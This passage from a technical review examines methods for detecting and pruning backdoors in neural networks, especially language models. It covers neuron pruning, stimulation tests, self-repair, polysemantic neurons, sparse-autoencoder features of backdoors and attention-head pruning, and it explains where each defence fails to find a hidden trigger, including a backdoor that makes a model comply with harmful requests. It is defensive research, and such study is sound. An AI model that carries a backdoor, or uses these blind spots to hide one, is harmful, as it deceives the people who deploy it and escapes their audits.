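RNP's developers also propose it for detecting backdoors, because the unlearned network reveals the target label. It identified the correct label every time for ten attacks, whereas Neural Cleanse's success rate was between 0% and 95%. But all of those networks had a backdoor. RNP reports the label that the unlearned network predicts most often, and a clean network would also predict some label after unlearning. The result therefore can't establish by itself that a network has a backdoor, but it is useful once a defender has other reasons to suspect one.

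The stopping rules give some idea of what each method would do to a network with no backdoor:

| Method | Verdict on the network | What it would prune from a clean network |
|---|---|---|
| ANP | None | Any neuron whose mask falls below 0.2 |
| RNP | None, though it always names a label | Neurons until accuracy drops by about two points |
| CLP | None | Any channel more than three standard deviations above its layer's average |
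| MNP | Yes | 30 neurons, if the defender prunes regardless of the verdict |

CLP would probably do little damage to a clean network. If the scores in a clean ResNet-18 followed a bell curve, about six or seven of its 4,810 channels would exceed the threshold by chance. ANP's effect is harder to predict. Wu and Wang found that perturbing clean networks also caused errors, and they suspect that ANP prunes some sensitive neurons unrelated to a backdoor, but they never ran the full pruning procedure on a clean network.

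The number of pruned neurons can help show whether a supplier has tampered with a model only when compared with the number the same method removes from similar clean models. Abad and colleagues list behaviour under benign conditions among the things defence papers report too rarely.

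## What the tests run into in a transformer

Researchers built dormancy ranking, ABS and ANP for image classifiers, where a neuron can switch off completely and the network picks from a short list of labels. Neither is true of a language model. Some of the resulting problems follow from the architecture's equations alone, and researchers have measured others, though mostly in models without a backdoor.

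### Silence in a gated neuron

Fine-pruning needs neurons that are inactive on clean inputs. *Prox* (2026) describes SwiGLU, which applies SiLU to the gate, as the most widely used gated MLP design and gives Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral as examples. SwiGLU activations can be negative and are almost never exactly zero.

Negative values can make an active neuron look dormant when neurons are ranked by average activation. If a neuron's activation is 3 on half of the clean tokens and −3 on the other half, its average is zero, so fine-pruning would delete it early even though it is active on every token. Averaging absolute values fixes this, but a closed gate still doesn't guarantee a small activation. SiLU can return about −0.28 for a negative gate score, and if the other factor is 20, the activation is −5.6.

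The defender therefore has to choose a threshold, and no single value suits the whole model. According to *Activation Sparsity Opportunities for Compressing General Large Language Models* (2024), 65% of the activations in the first layer of Phi-3, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, are below 0.1. In its deeper layers, the threshold would have to be about 1.1 to exclude 60% of activations.

Research on making language models faster gives some idea of how many activations can be set to zero with little loss of performance. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) kept only the activations in a layer with the largest absolute values, enough to make up a share $p$ of the layer's total, and set the rest to zero. With activations of 8, −5, 3, −2, 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 (invented numbers) and $p=0.9$, this rule keeps the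 first four. They looked for the largest share of zeros at which a model retained 99% of its performance. This share varied substantially between tasks and tended to grow with model size.

Gated models tolerate less pruning of activations than ReLU models. In *Efficient LLM Inference using Dynamic Input Pruning and Cache-Aware Masking* (2024), Mistral-7B could lose about 50% of its activations before its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by 1%. A version converted to ReLU could lose more than 90%. *ReLU² Wins* (2024) puts the limit for LLaMA at about 70%, but it measures the size of each neuron's output instead of its activation. Output size is also the better measure for a defender, since a small activation can still matter if the neuron's output vector is long.

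The model uses a different set of neurons for each token, so these percentages don't show how many neurons a defender could delete permanently. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022) found that each input to a transformer's MLP activates few neurons, but all inputs together may activate every neuron, some very rarely.

Rarely active neurons are a bigger problem in language models than in a classifier with ten classes, where a few hundred images cover everything the network is supposed to do. Suppose a neuron helps with a legitimate subject that comes up in one text out of 10,000. A clean sample of 500 texts has a 95% chance ($0.9999^{500}$) of missing the subject, and the neuron, inactive on the whole sample, will then look just like a trigger detector. The defender would need about 30,000 texts to have a 95% chance of seeing the neuron active at least once.

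Zeng and colleagues avoid thresholds by calling a set of neurons dormant if forcing their gates to zero hardly changes the next-token probabilities on ordinary inputs. To find such a set in the last layer, they take the 256 neurons with the smallest maximum output as candidates and repeatedly add the one that changes the predictions least when silenced. In models with 8 billion and 27 billion parameters, they could silence 128 neurons while keeping the average KL divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, below 0.001. By a standard bound, the probability of any given next token then shifts by at most about two percentage points on average.

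This is a better definition, but it doesn't separate compromised neurons from unused ones. Zeng and colleagues found these neurons in ordinary models before planting anything, and the definition still depends on which clean inputs the defender has.

### Perturbing a closed gate

ANP switches on a trigger detector by making small changes to a neuron's weights and its added constant (the bias). Llama models have no biases in their MLPs, so ANP can only scale the weights, and scaling by a positive number never changes the sign of the gate score. If the score is −4, for example, scaling the gate vector by anything from 0.6 to 1.4 gives a score between −2.4 and −5.6, and the gate stays closed. ANP could open it only indirectly, by perturbing other parts of the model enough to change the neuron's input. This follows from the formula, but measuring how often the indirect route works would take an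 experiment.

RNP, the unlearning method, relies on the damaged network defaulting to the target label. A language model that has unlearned ordinary text has no comparable label unless the backdoor always produces the same words.

### Pushing one neuron without limit

ABS raises a neuron's activation until the slopes of the output scores stop changing. In a transformer, raising any neuron's activation that far forces some token on every prompt, whether or not the neuron is compromised. This result is derived rather than found by experiment.

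Let $r$ be the residual stream at the last token just after the neuron's layer, and $a_n$ the neuron's ordinary activation. The defender changes the activation to $x$. At the end of the model the stream is

$$z(x)=r+(x-a_n)\,d_n+c(x)$$

where $d_n$ is the neuron's output vector and $c(x)$ is everything the later layers add. The model then normalises the stream and multiplies it by the matrix $W_U$ to get the token scores. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write these steps as

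$$\text{scores}=W_U\,G\,\frac{z}{\sigma(z)},\qquad \sigma(z)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}z_i^2}$$

where $D$ is the number of dimensions and $G$ a fixed rescaling of each. (They multiply in the opposite order, which makes no difference.)

Each later layer also normalises the stream before reading it. However large $x$ becomes, the vector that a layer reads has a limited length, so the layer's output is limited as well. For the MLP this holds because it is a continuous function of a limited input. An attention head's output is a weighted average of such vectors, put through a fixed matrix. Hence $c(x)$ stays below some fixed size while $(x-a_n)\,d_n$ keeps growing, and

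$$\frac{z(x)}{\sigma(z(x))}\;\longrightarrow\;\sqrt{D}\,\frac{d_n}{\lVert d_n\rVert},\qquad \text{scores}\;\longrightarrow\;\sqrt{D}\;\frac{W_U\,G\,d_n}{\lVert d_n\rVert}\qquad (x\to\infty)$$

The prompt affects only $r$ and $c(x)$, and neither appears in the limit, so the same token scores highest for every prompt unless two tokens tie. Pushing the activation towards minus infinity reverses the vector and usually makes a different token score highest, again for every prompt.

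A small example shows how this happens. Take a stream with two dimensions and three tokens, "yes", "no" and "the", whose scores are the first coordinate, minus the first coordinate, and the second coordinate. One prompt gives the stream (6, 2) and another gives (−5, 1). The neuron's output vector is (0, 1), and there are no later layers. After normalisation the scores are:

| Push | First prompt: "yes" | First prompt: "the" | Second prompt: "no" | Second prompt: "the" |
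|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.34 | 0.45 | 1.39 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 1.18 | 0.78 | 1.21 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 0.16 | 1.40 | 0.14 | 1.41 |

Pushing the neuron by 2 leaves both answers unchanged, and pushing it by 50 turns both into "the". The neuron writes in the direction of a common word and isn't part of any backdoor.

Zeng and colleagues prove a closely related result for the last layer, where a large enough output along a suitable vector gives a chosen token the highest score. Normalisation isn't needed there, since dividing all scores by the same number doesn't change their order. It matters for neurons in earlier layers because, without it, the output of a later gated MLP could grow with the square of the push and outweigh $d_n$.

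ReLU classifiers have a similar weakness. For very large $x$, each label's score becomes a straight line whose slope generally doesn't depend on the image, so the label with the largest slope gets the highest score on every image. In a transformer, the curves flatten out instead. ABS would accept the flat part as the end of the curve, but the defender could compute everything it measures there from $W_U\,G\,d_n$ without running any prompts.

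### A realistic range

The obvious remedy is to keep the activation within the range the neuron normally reaches. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, show why this range is more informative. They took pairs of statements that differed in a single detail, one true and one false, and asked four language models to judge them. They then moved a neuron's activation from its value on one statement towards its value on the other. Between those values, the contributions of most of the later components they examined changed almost linearly. Beyond that range, the responses levelled off, as the derivation suggests they would, although other causes are possible.

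Their results also show that a realistic range doesn't remove false alarms. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, swapping the activation of one neuron in layer 18 removed 52.7% of the model's preference for the correct verdict. That neuron promotes "true" and "yes" and suppresses "false". Like the antler neuron, it is an ordinary neuron that strongly influences one answer, at least for this kind of question.

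Choosing the range of activations to test is a second difficulty, because the defender doesn't have the trigger. In the airplane-and-car illustration by Liu and colleagues, the trigger raises the compromised neuron's activation from 20 to 70. If clean inputs never take such a neuron much above 20, a defender who tests only that range will not see what the neuron does at 70. The weights set a ceiling, since $|a_n|$ can't exceed $\lVert g_n\rVert\,\lVert u_n\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert^2$, but with 4,096 dimensions and an input in a random direction, that ceiling is roughly 4,000 times a typical activation, which is far too high to help. A workable compromise might be to limit each neuron to the largest output that any neuron in its layer produces on clean text, though this would still miss a backdoor that relies on an unusually large activation.

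ABS dealt with unrealistic activations by searching for an image pattern that produces them. It could adjust pixels gradually, but a search over text has to choose among separate tokens. Llama-3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are about 2 × 10¹⁵ possible three-token strings. Li and colleagues found that variants of a trigger, made by splitting it into syllables or groups of characters, could also activate backdoors in two 7-billion-parameter models, which may make the search easier.

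### Removing a part that others can replace

Pruning assumes that removing a neuron also removes its effect. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons, whose output vectors all lie in a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, or 112 vectors per dimension. Other neurons can therefore write in any direction that one neuron uses. Experiments have found that other parts of a model can compensate when one is removed, an effect called self-repair.

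McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family as it completed factual statements. They replaced the output of one attention layer with that layer's output on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the original answer, and late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the most likely token, lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

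Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found a messier picture when they replaced the outputs of single attention heads on ordinary text. Repair was incomplete, and it varied so much from one token to the next that they doubted a single explanation. Some of it was pure arithmetic. Let $S$ and $S'$ be the final normalisation factors before and after the removal, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ the change in the head's direct contribution to the correct token's score. If no other component responds, the score changes by

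$$\Delta\text{score}=\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,\text{score}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the score is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and removing it shortens the stream so that $S/S'$ is 1.02. Normalisation then scales the remaining 9.5 up to 9.69, so the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this as a rough figure. A few neurons in the last layer also accounted for much of the repair. These neurons differed between prompts, so a defender couldn't simply remove them along with the head.

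Ahmad and colleagues argue that nothing switches on when a part goes missing. In their account, some components oppose the signal from an important neuron all the time, and removing the neuron removes what they were opposing. They model the contribution of a later component $r$ as

$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is 1 when the important neuron has its ordinary activation and −1 when it has the value from the opposite statement. A negative $\gamma_r$ marks a counterweight. Of 81 components they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases they checked, much less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate, though the two groups intervened in different ways. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) also reports that corrections occur in ordinary use,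 several times on nearly every token.

On the same scale, setting a neuron to zero can be a large push rather than a neutral removal. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on true statements and 4 on false ones. The false value is one unit below the midpoint of 5, while zero is five units below it, so pruning this neuron pushes the model much further towards "false" than any false statement would. Replacing the activation with its average on clean inputs would usually be a smaller push.

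Self-repair may matter less in larger models. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed attention heads that help a model recall the right name from earlier in a sentence. They compared models at the point where the removed heads had contributed 0.5 to the gap between the scores for the right and wrong names. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model made up for the entire loss. In the 12-billion-parameter model, about 0.38 of the 0.5 remained lost. The larger model still had backup heads, and preventing them from responding made the loss worse, but their combined effect was small. The study tested only attention heads, on one task.

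None of these experiments involved a backdoor. Counterweights respond to a signal in the stream wherever it comes from, so they could plausibly offset part of the effect of removing a compromised neuron. Since repair is usually partial, pruning the right neurons should still lower the ASR. Repair is a greater problem for tests that remove one neuron at a time and look for a large change, because a well-compensated neuron will look unimportant.

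### No target label

ABS compares a classifier's labels, which numbered between four and 2,622 in its evaluation. A language model chooses among far more tokens, but the number itself is no obstacle because one forward pass gives all their scores.

The ranking rule needs to change, however. ABS favours neurons that raise one label much more than any other. The verdict neuron in Llama-3-8B-Instruct promotes "true", "yes" and "YES" together, so the gap between its top two tokens could be small. ABS would then treat it like a neuron for a feature that two classes share, and could miss a compromised neuron for the same reason. Ahmad and colleagues avoid this by averaging the scores of up to five spellings of "true" and subtracting the average for "false". A defender could do the same for any two answers chosen in advance.

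The main difficulty is choosing which output tokens to measure. A model with the "pls" backdoor may begin its harmful answers with "Sure", "Here" or the first step of a recipe. Other backdoors might change the tone of an answer, or its treatment of one politician. ABS looks for a token whose score rises on every prompt, and these backdoors don't have to produce one. Li and colleagues similarly object that earlier neuron-pruning methods were designed to correct a flipped label, whereas a backdoor in a chat model can change the whole answer.

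Li and colleagues counted an attack as successful if a second language model judged that the response answered the harmful question. A stimulation test could also use a judge, but it would have to generate and judge an answer for every setting of every neuron. The defender would also have to tell the judge what to look for, which is easy for refusals but may not be possible for a backdoor that nobody has thought of.

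### The cost of screening

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons. With 10 prompts and 10 activation levels, screening each neuron separately takes

$$32\times 14{,}336\times 10\times 10=45{,}875{,}200$$

passes. Each is a partial pass, because the layers before the stimulated neuron don't change, and on average it covers about half of the model. If the defender stimulates only the last token of each prompt and stores the results for the others, a pass takes about 8 billion arithmetic operations. The total is about 3.6 × 10¹⁷, or roughly an hour on one chip that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second.

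Generating 100 tokens per test would raise this to about 100 hours, plus the work of judging 46 million answers. A company about to deploy a model could afford both. If the defender can express the suspected behaviour as a score, they can instead use one backward pass per prompt, the calculation that training uses to adjust weights, to get the slope of that score with respect to all 458,752 activations. The slope predicts the effect of changing an activation reasonably well only where the score's response is close to a straight line.

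Groups of neurons are another matter. The number of pairs is

$$\frac{458{,}752\times 458{,}751}{2}\approx 1.05\times 10^{11}$$

Testing each pair of neurons on 10 prompts, with one activation level per neuron, would take the same chip more than three years. With ten levels per neuron, each pair has 100 combinations, and the test would take over 300 years. A laboratory with 1,000 such chips could finish the one-level test in just over a day and the ten-level test in about four months. But there are 1.6 × 10¹⁶ groups of three neurons, too many for anyone to test exhaustively, and a backdoor from poisoned data might involve thousands of neurons.

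Scale therefore rules out searching through groups of neurons, but a defender can still test each neuron once. Even with more computing power, the defender wouldn't know which behaviour to look for or what activation an unknown trigger produces. More clean text would activate some of the neurons that have rare but legitimate uses, but a neuron that stays inactive on all of it could still be either unused or part of a backdoor.

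## Whether a language model's neurons have one meaning each

A defender who finds a neuron involved in a backdoor has to decide whether to prune it. If the same neuron helps the model write French, pruning it will damage the model's French. How often this happens depends on how many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. Until recently, most interpretability researchers, who study how networks compute their outputs, thought that most neurons in language models were polysemantic. Several studies from 2026 dispute this. Even if they are right, a backdoor could involve many neurons that each have a single clear meaning.

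### Superposition

The best-known early example of a polysemantic neuron is one in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation became superposition, the idea that a network with more features than neurons stores the features as overlapping combinations of neurons. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with toy networks that had to compress a list of features into a smaller number of neurons and then reconstruct the list. When most features were usually absent, the networks learned to store more features than they had neurons, because overlapping features cause errors only when they occur together. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular account of this research, describes a case with 400 features and 30 neurons.

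Suppose a model uses two neurons, P and Q, for three features: a trigger word, French text and program code (the numbers are invented). The trigger sets the neurons to (1, 0), French sets them to (0.6, 0.8) and code to (−0.6, 0.8). Later layers detect a feature $f$ by comparing the activations with that feature's own pair of numbers, $(f_P, f_Q)$:

$$\text{reading}_f=2.5\,\max(0,\;f_P\,P+f_Q\,Q-0.6)$$

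Subtracting 0.6 filters out the overlap between features. The readings below are for trigger, French and code, in that order:

| Text contains | P | Q | Both neurons present | P pruned | Q pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| French | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.1, 0.1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Code | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0.1, 0.1 | 0, 0, 0 |

With both neurons present, the model identifies each feature perfectly. Pruning P removes the trigger detector, but it also cuts the reading for French to a tenth, and the model can no longer distinguish French from code. The scheme fails when features occur together. A text with both the trigger and code sets the neurons to (0.4, 0.8), which later layers read as 0.7 for French and zero for the trigger and code.

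Early measurements suggested that language models were full of neurons that mixed several meanings. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire recounts two of these measurements in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a one-layer language model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. In an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started, only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, even by the most generous measure.

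Researchers responded by looking for features in combinations of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

$$x\approx b+\sum_{j=1}^{m}h_j\,d_j,\qquad h_j\ge 0$$

The list is usually much longer than $x$, and training keeps most of the feature activations $h_j$ at zero. In the example above, an ideal autoencoder would find the three directions (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8). A defender could then subtract the trigger's direction and leave French and code intact, which pruning a neuron can't do.

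### The challenge to polysemanticity

Cammarata now argues that researchers misread the early evidence. The argument rests partly on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, which treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

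These percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job. One neuron responds most strongly to the *Titanic*, but its weak activations include stories of other voyages and technologies such as steam engines. Cammarata treats these as parts of one concept, but a stricter rater might count several. Cammarata calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis, so the 90% is best treated as a rough estimate.

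On this account, neurons seem to mix concepts because they branch out from one concept to related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A network with too few neurons would merge related concepts, such as different kinds of car, instead of packing unrelated ones together. Cammarata reports this pattern in improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) fits the older view better. It describes language models in which only a limited number of neurons in each MLP can be active at once, which makes most neurons easy to interpret. It also traces how compression then produces polysemantic neurons.

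Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), also at Goodfire, studied this more systematically in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token through a few of many small MLPs called experts. For each neuron they studied, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output, and grouped these patterns into modes. Most of these neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect, though some were polysemantic.

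They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given one of these descriptions, a second model could distinguish texts that activated the neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, since even a description as vague as "legal language" would rule out most random texts.

In the same model, silencing the 92.2% of expert neurons with the weakest activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, checked how this varies across 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to keep the rise in loss within the same limit fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token grew from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the larger model has more neurons. This reply measures how many neurons a model uses rather than what they mean, so it does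 not test the 90% estimate. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to do that.

Shone and Dunlap approached the question from the other end in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), published by Anthropic. Most earlier work asked what makes a neuron fire, whereas they looked at what it adds to the residual stream. To translate a neuron's output vector $d_n$ into words, they used the J-lens, a technique from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. As Elie explains in *J-space, open models*, the researcher nudges the residual stream at layer $\ell$, records how the final layer responds, and averages over many prompts to get a matrix $J_\ell$. The neuron's typical effect on the token scores is then roughly

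$$a_n\,W_U\,J_\ell\,d_n$$

where $a_n$ is its activation and $W_U$ converts the stream into token scores.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, neuron 2760 in layer 28 adds the token "John" in texts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in texts about the writer of the fourth Gospel. This neuron has one meaning when judged by its output, even though its inputs come from unrelated subjects.

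The 1% figure concerns single moments, so a neuron that contributes different concepts in different texts could still pass. The J-lens also averages over prompts and expresses everything as words. A trigger detector in a middle layer might matter only to later layers and favour no particular word, which would make it hard to read with the J-lens.

All these studies describe neurons mainly from ordinary text. In reply to the Goodfire work, testingthewaters (2026) noted in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that interpretability was supposed to reveal unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Backdoors are an extreme case, because a neuron might fit a clear description across billions of tokens and still respond to a trigger that none of those tokens contains.

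Tigges and colleagues offer a partial remedy, since their agents could write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. This resembles the second stage of ABS, which searches for an input that activates a suspicious neuron. But the agents started from a description of the neuron, and a description based on clean text contains no information about an unrelated trigger.

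### One meaning per neuron, many neurons per behaviour

Pruning the John neuron could weaken the model's knowledge of both the software and the Gospel, even though the neuron has only one meaning. A compromised neuron could also have only one meaning. Suppose a backdoor makes a model comply with harmful requests by activating a neuron that promotes "Sure" at the start of an answer. The model also uses that neuron in ordinary helpful answers. Such a backdoor needs only a new connection between the trigger and an existing neuron, not a separate neuron for the harmful behaviour.

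Fine-tuning seems to reuse functions that neurons learned in pretraining, the long initial training on general text. Shone and Dunlap reached this conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) by comparing models fine-tuned to have backdoors and other hidden behaviours with their original versions, neuron by neuron. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, but it requires a trustworthy copy of the original model.

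A single behaviour can also depend on many neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits built from neurons can be as small as those built from sparse autoencoder features. Controlling something as simple as whether a verb agrees with its subject still took about 100 neurons.

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched for such groups without choosing the behaviours in advance. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts and scored each neuron by how much it influenced the most likely next token $\hat y$:

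$$\text{score}_n=\left|a_n\,\frac{\partial \log p(\hat y)}{\partial a_n}\right|$$

They linked neurons that ranked among the top five in their layers on the same prompts more often than expected by chance, then used a clustering algorithm to split the resulting network into groups. They tested each group on new prompts. A group passed if removing it substantially changed the prediction, but keeping it while removing almost all the other neurons in the same layers did not.

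One group of six neurons, in six layers, makes the model continue "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Removing all six changed the next-token probabilities greatly, with a median KL divergence of 4.99. Another test kept only these six and four others that rank among the most important neurons on more than 20% of all prompts. Keeping just these ten of the 86,016 neurons in those layers gave a median KL divergence of 0.053.

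The researchers then removed members of the group in different combinations, with the other neurons in the six layers still switched off:

| Neurons removed from the group | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| All except the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| All six | 4.56 |

A defender who pruned one neuron at a time would conclude that none of the six neurons mattered. Stimulation might do better, because the neuron in layer 14 could produce most of the effect alone. Both results were found in an ordinary grammatical habit, not a backdoor, but a backdoor with the same redundancy would still work after losing any single neuron. Other groups of neurons are more fragile. In one that copies words from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the KL divergence from 0.05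 to 7.37.

This clustering avoids testing every combination of neurons, which would be impossible, but it needs examples of the behaviour. Shilov and colleagues linked two neurons only if they appeared together on at least five prompts, so the method would miss a backdoor whose trigger never occurs in the sample. On ordinary text, some group of at most 128 neurons passed the tests for at least one layer on only 10.3% of the new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. The model's behaviour on the remaining prompts may depend on larger groups or on groups that the method failed to find.

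### Positive and negative activations

A gated neuron's activation can be negative, in which case the neuron subtracts its output vector instead of adding it. The John neuron, for example, promotes "John" through its negative activations. Tigges and colleagues found that most of a neuron's influence comes from roughly the top 3% and bottom 3% of its activations.

This creates a further problem for dormancy tests. Even averaging absolute values gives the neuron only one score. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on half of all clean tokens, 0 on the other half, and −9 on the trigger. Its average and its average absolute value on clean text are both 2, so fine-pruning would treat it as active and probably keep it. Separate averages for the two poles would reveal the difference:

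$$\text{mean}\,\max(0,a_n)=2,\qquad \text{mean}\,\max(0,-a_n)=0$$

The neuron is active, but its negative pole is dormant. A defender could remove only that pole by replacing $a_n$ with $\max(0,a_n)$, which would block the trigger's effect on this neuron without changing its ordinary function. In a real gated model, a dormant pole would rarely be completely inactive, so the defender would need a threshold. This would also remove dormant poles unrelated to a backdoor.

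A stimulation test that only raises activations would miss a backdoor that works by lowering one. A search for an input that strongly drives a neuron would have to run separately in each direction.

### Backdoor features in sparse autoencoders

In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for the features that backdoors use in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some attacks added the trigger to training texts and changed their labels. Others added it only to texts that already had the target label, which is harder to notice. For each feature, the researchers compared a clean and a backdoored model on the same texts with and without the trigger. They sorted the 60 features that contributed most to the backdoor into four types.

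The table gives an example of each type's activations in Gemma-2-9B-IT, and how many of the 60 features belonged to it. The ranges cover three kinds of trigger:

| Feature type | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, trigger | Count, labels changed | Count, labels kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 | 27–35 | 10–16 |
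| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 9–19 | 6–14 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 | 9–13 | 23–26 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 1–9 | 8–18 |

An interaction feature behaves like the dormant neurons of the early image classifiers. A mixed feature is active on clean text and more active when the trigger is present, so deleting it would also damage ordinary behaviour. When the attacker left the labels correct, mixed features were the most common type. So sparse autoencoders, which are meant to separate features, don't always separate a backdoor from normal functions.

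The counts depend on the sorting rule, which labels a feature "mixed" if it fails the tests for the other three types. The activation of the mixed feature in the table nearly doubled with the trigger, but it would have had to exceed about 64 for the feature to count as an interaction feature.

To check that such features help cause the backdoor, Zeng, Niu and colleagues set the suspicious features to their values in a reference model. When the reference was a clean fine-tuned model, this reduced the attack success rate to at most 15.4%, with little loss of clean accuracy. When it was the publicly available base model, up to 28.2% of attacks succeeded. They chose the features without knowing the trigger, by comparing the inputs to be protected with a small clean sample. However, these are the lowest rates they could reach without much loss of clean accuracy, and a defender who can't measure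 the attack success rate wouldn't know which setting achieves them.

A model can also use different features to detect a trigger and to produce the backdoor behaviour. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon, a family of English and French language models with harmless backdoors. One Latin phrase makes the models continue an English text in French, and another makes them continue it in German. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the models' attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream.

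In layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs all contained features that detected the French trigger perfectly or almost perfectly, but only the residual-stream features gave useful control. Activating one of them made the model switch to French on 89% of prompts without the trigger, compared with about 2% for features in the attention or MLP outputs. In the same run, deleting the selected residual-stream features cut the share of triggered texts that continued in French from 82% to 3%. Each feature combines many activations, so the result doesn't rule out that individual MLP neurons could control the switch. But strong activation on the trigger is not enough to identify what a defender should remove.

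The results for German were different. Deleting features from the residual stream reduced the German rate from 92% to zero, but activating a feature almost never produced German without the trigger. Antoun and colleagues suggest this is because the models saw far less German than French in training. A test that only stimulated features would have missed these.

The researchers also trained autoencoders on text without any triggers, to approximate a defender who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger. In layer 15, some features could still switch the language, but the autoencoder's errors had already disabled most or all of the backdoor, so the researchers couldn't test removal fairly. In layer 26, deleting features lowered the French rate from 75% to 39% and the German rate from 92% to 39%. However, the researchers chose which features to delete using triggered prompts, which a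 real defender would not have.

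## Pruning and tracing attention heads

A defender who can't test every group of neurons can test larger parts instead. Several researchers have chosen the attention head, which moves information between token positions. At position $i$, a head takes the vector $x_i$ and computes

$$\text{head}(i)=W_O\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,W_V x_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d)}$$

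where $q_i=W_Qx_i$, $k_j=W_Kx_j$ and $d$ is the length of these two vectors. The attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ are positive and add up to 1. They determine how much the head copies from each position $j$, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it copies.

A head consists of four matrices and a neuron of two or three vectors, so a model has far fewer heads than neurons. BERT-base, a small language model that researchers often turn into a text classifier, has 144 heads and 36,864 neurons. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads and 352,256 neurons. BERT-base's heads form only 10,296 pairs, few enough to test them all. But removing one head from BERT-base deletes about as many weights as removing 128 neurons, so pruning heads is much less precise than pruning neurons.

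### PURE

Zhao, Xu and Yuan (2024), in *Defense against Backdoor Attack on Pre-trained Language Models via Head Pruning*, designed PURE for a user who downloads BERT from a stranger and has only clean texts for checking it. BERT adds a marker token to the start of every text and classifies the text from that marker's final vector. Earlier research had found that, in a backdoored BERT, a trigger word can receive most of the marker's attention in certain heads. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in the top 1% of heads, where backdoored models attended much more to triggers than to other tokens, while clean models showed no such difference.

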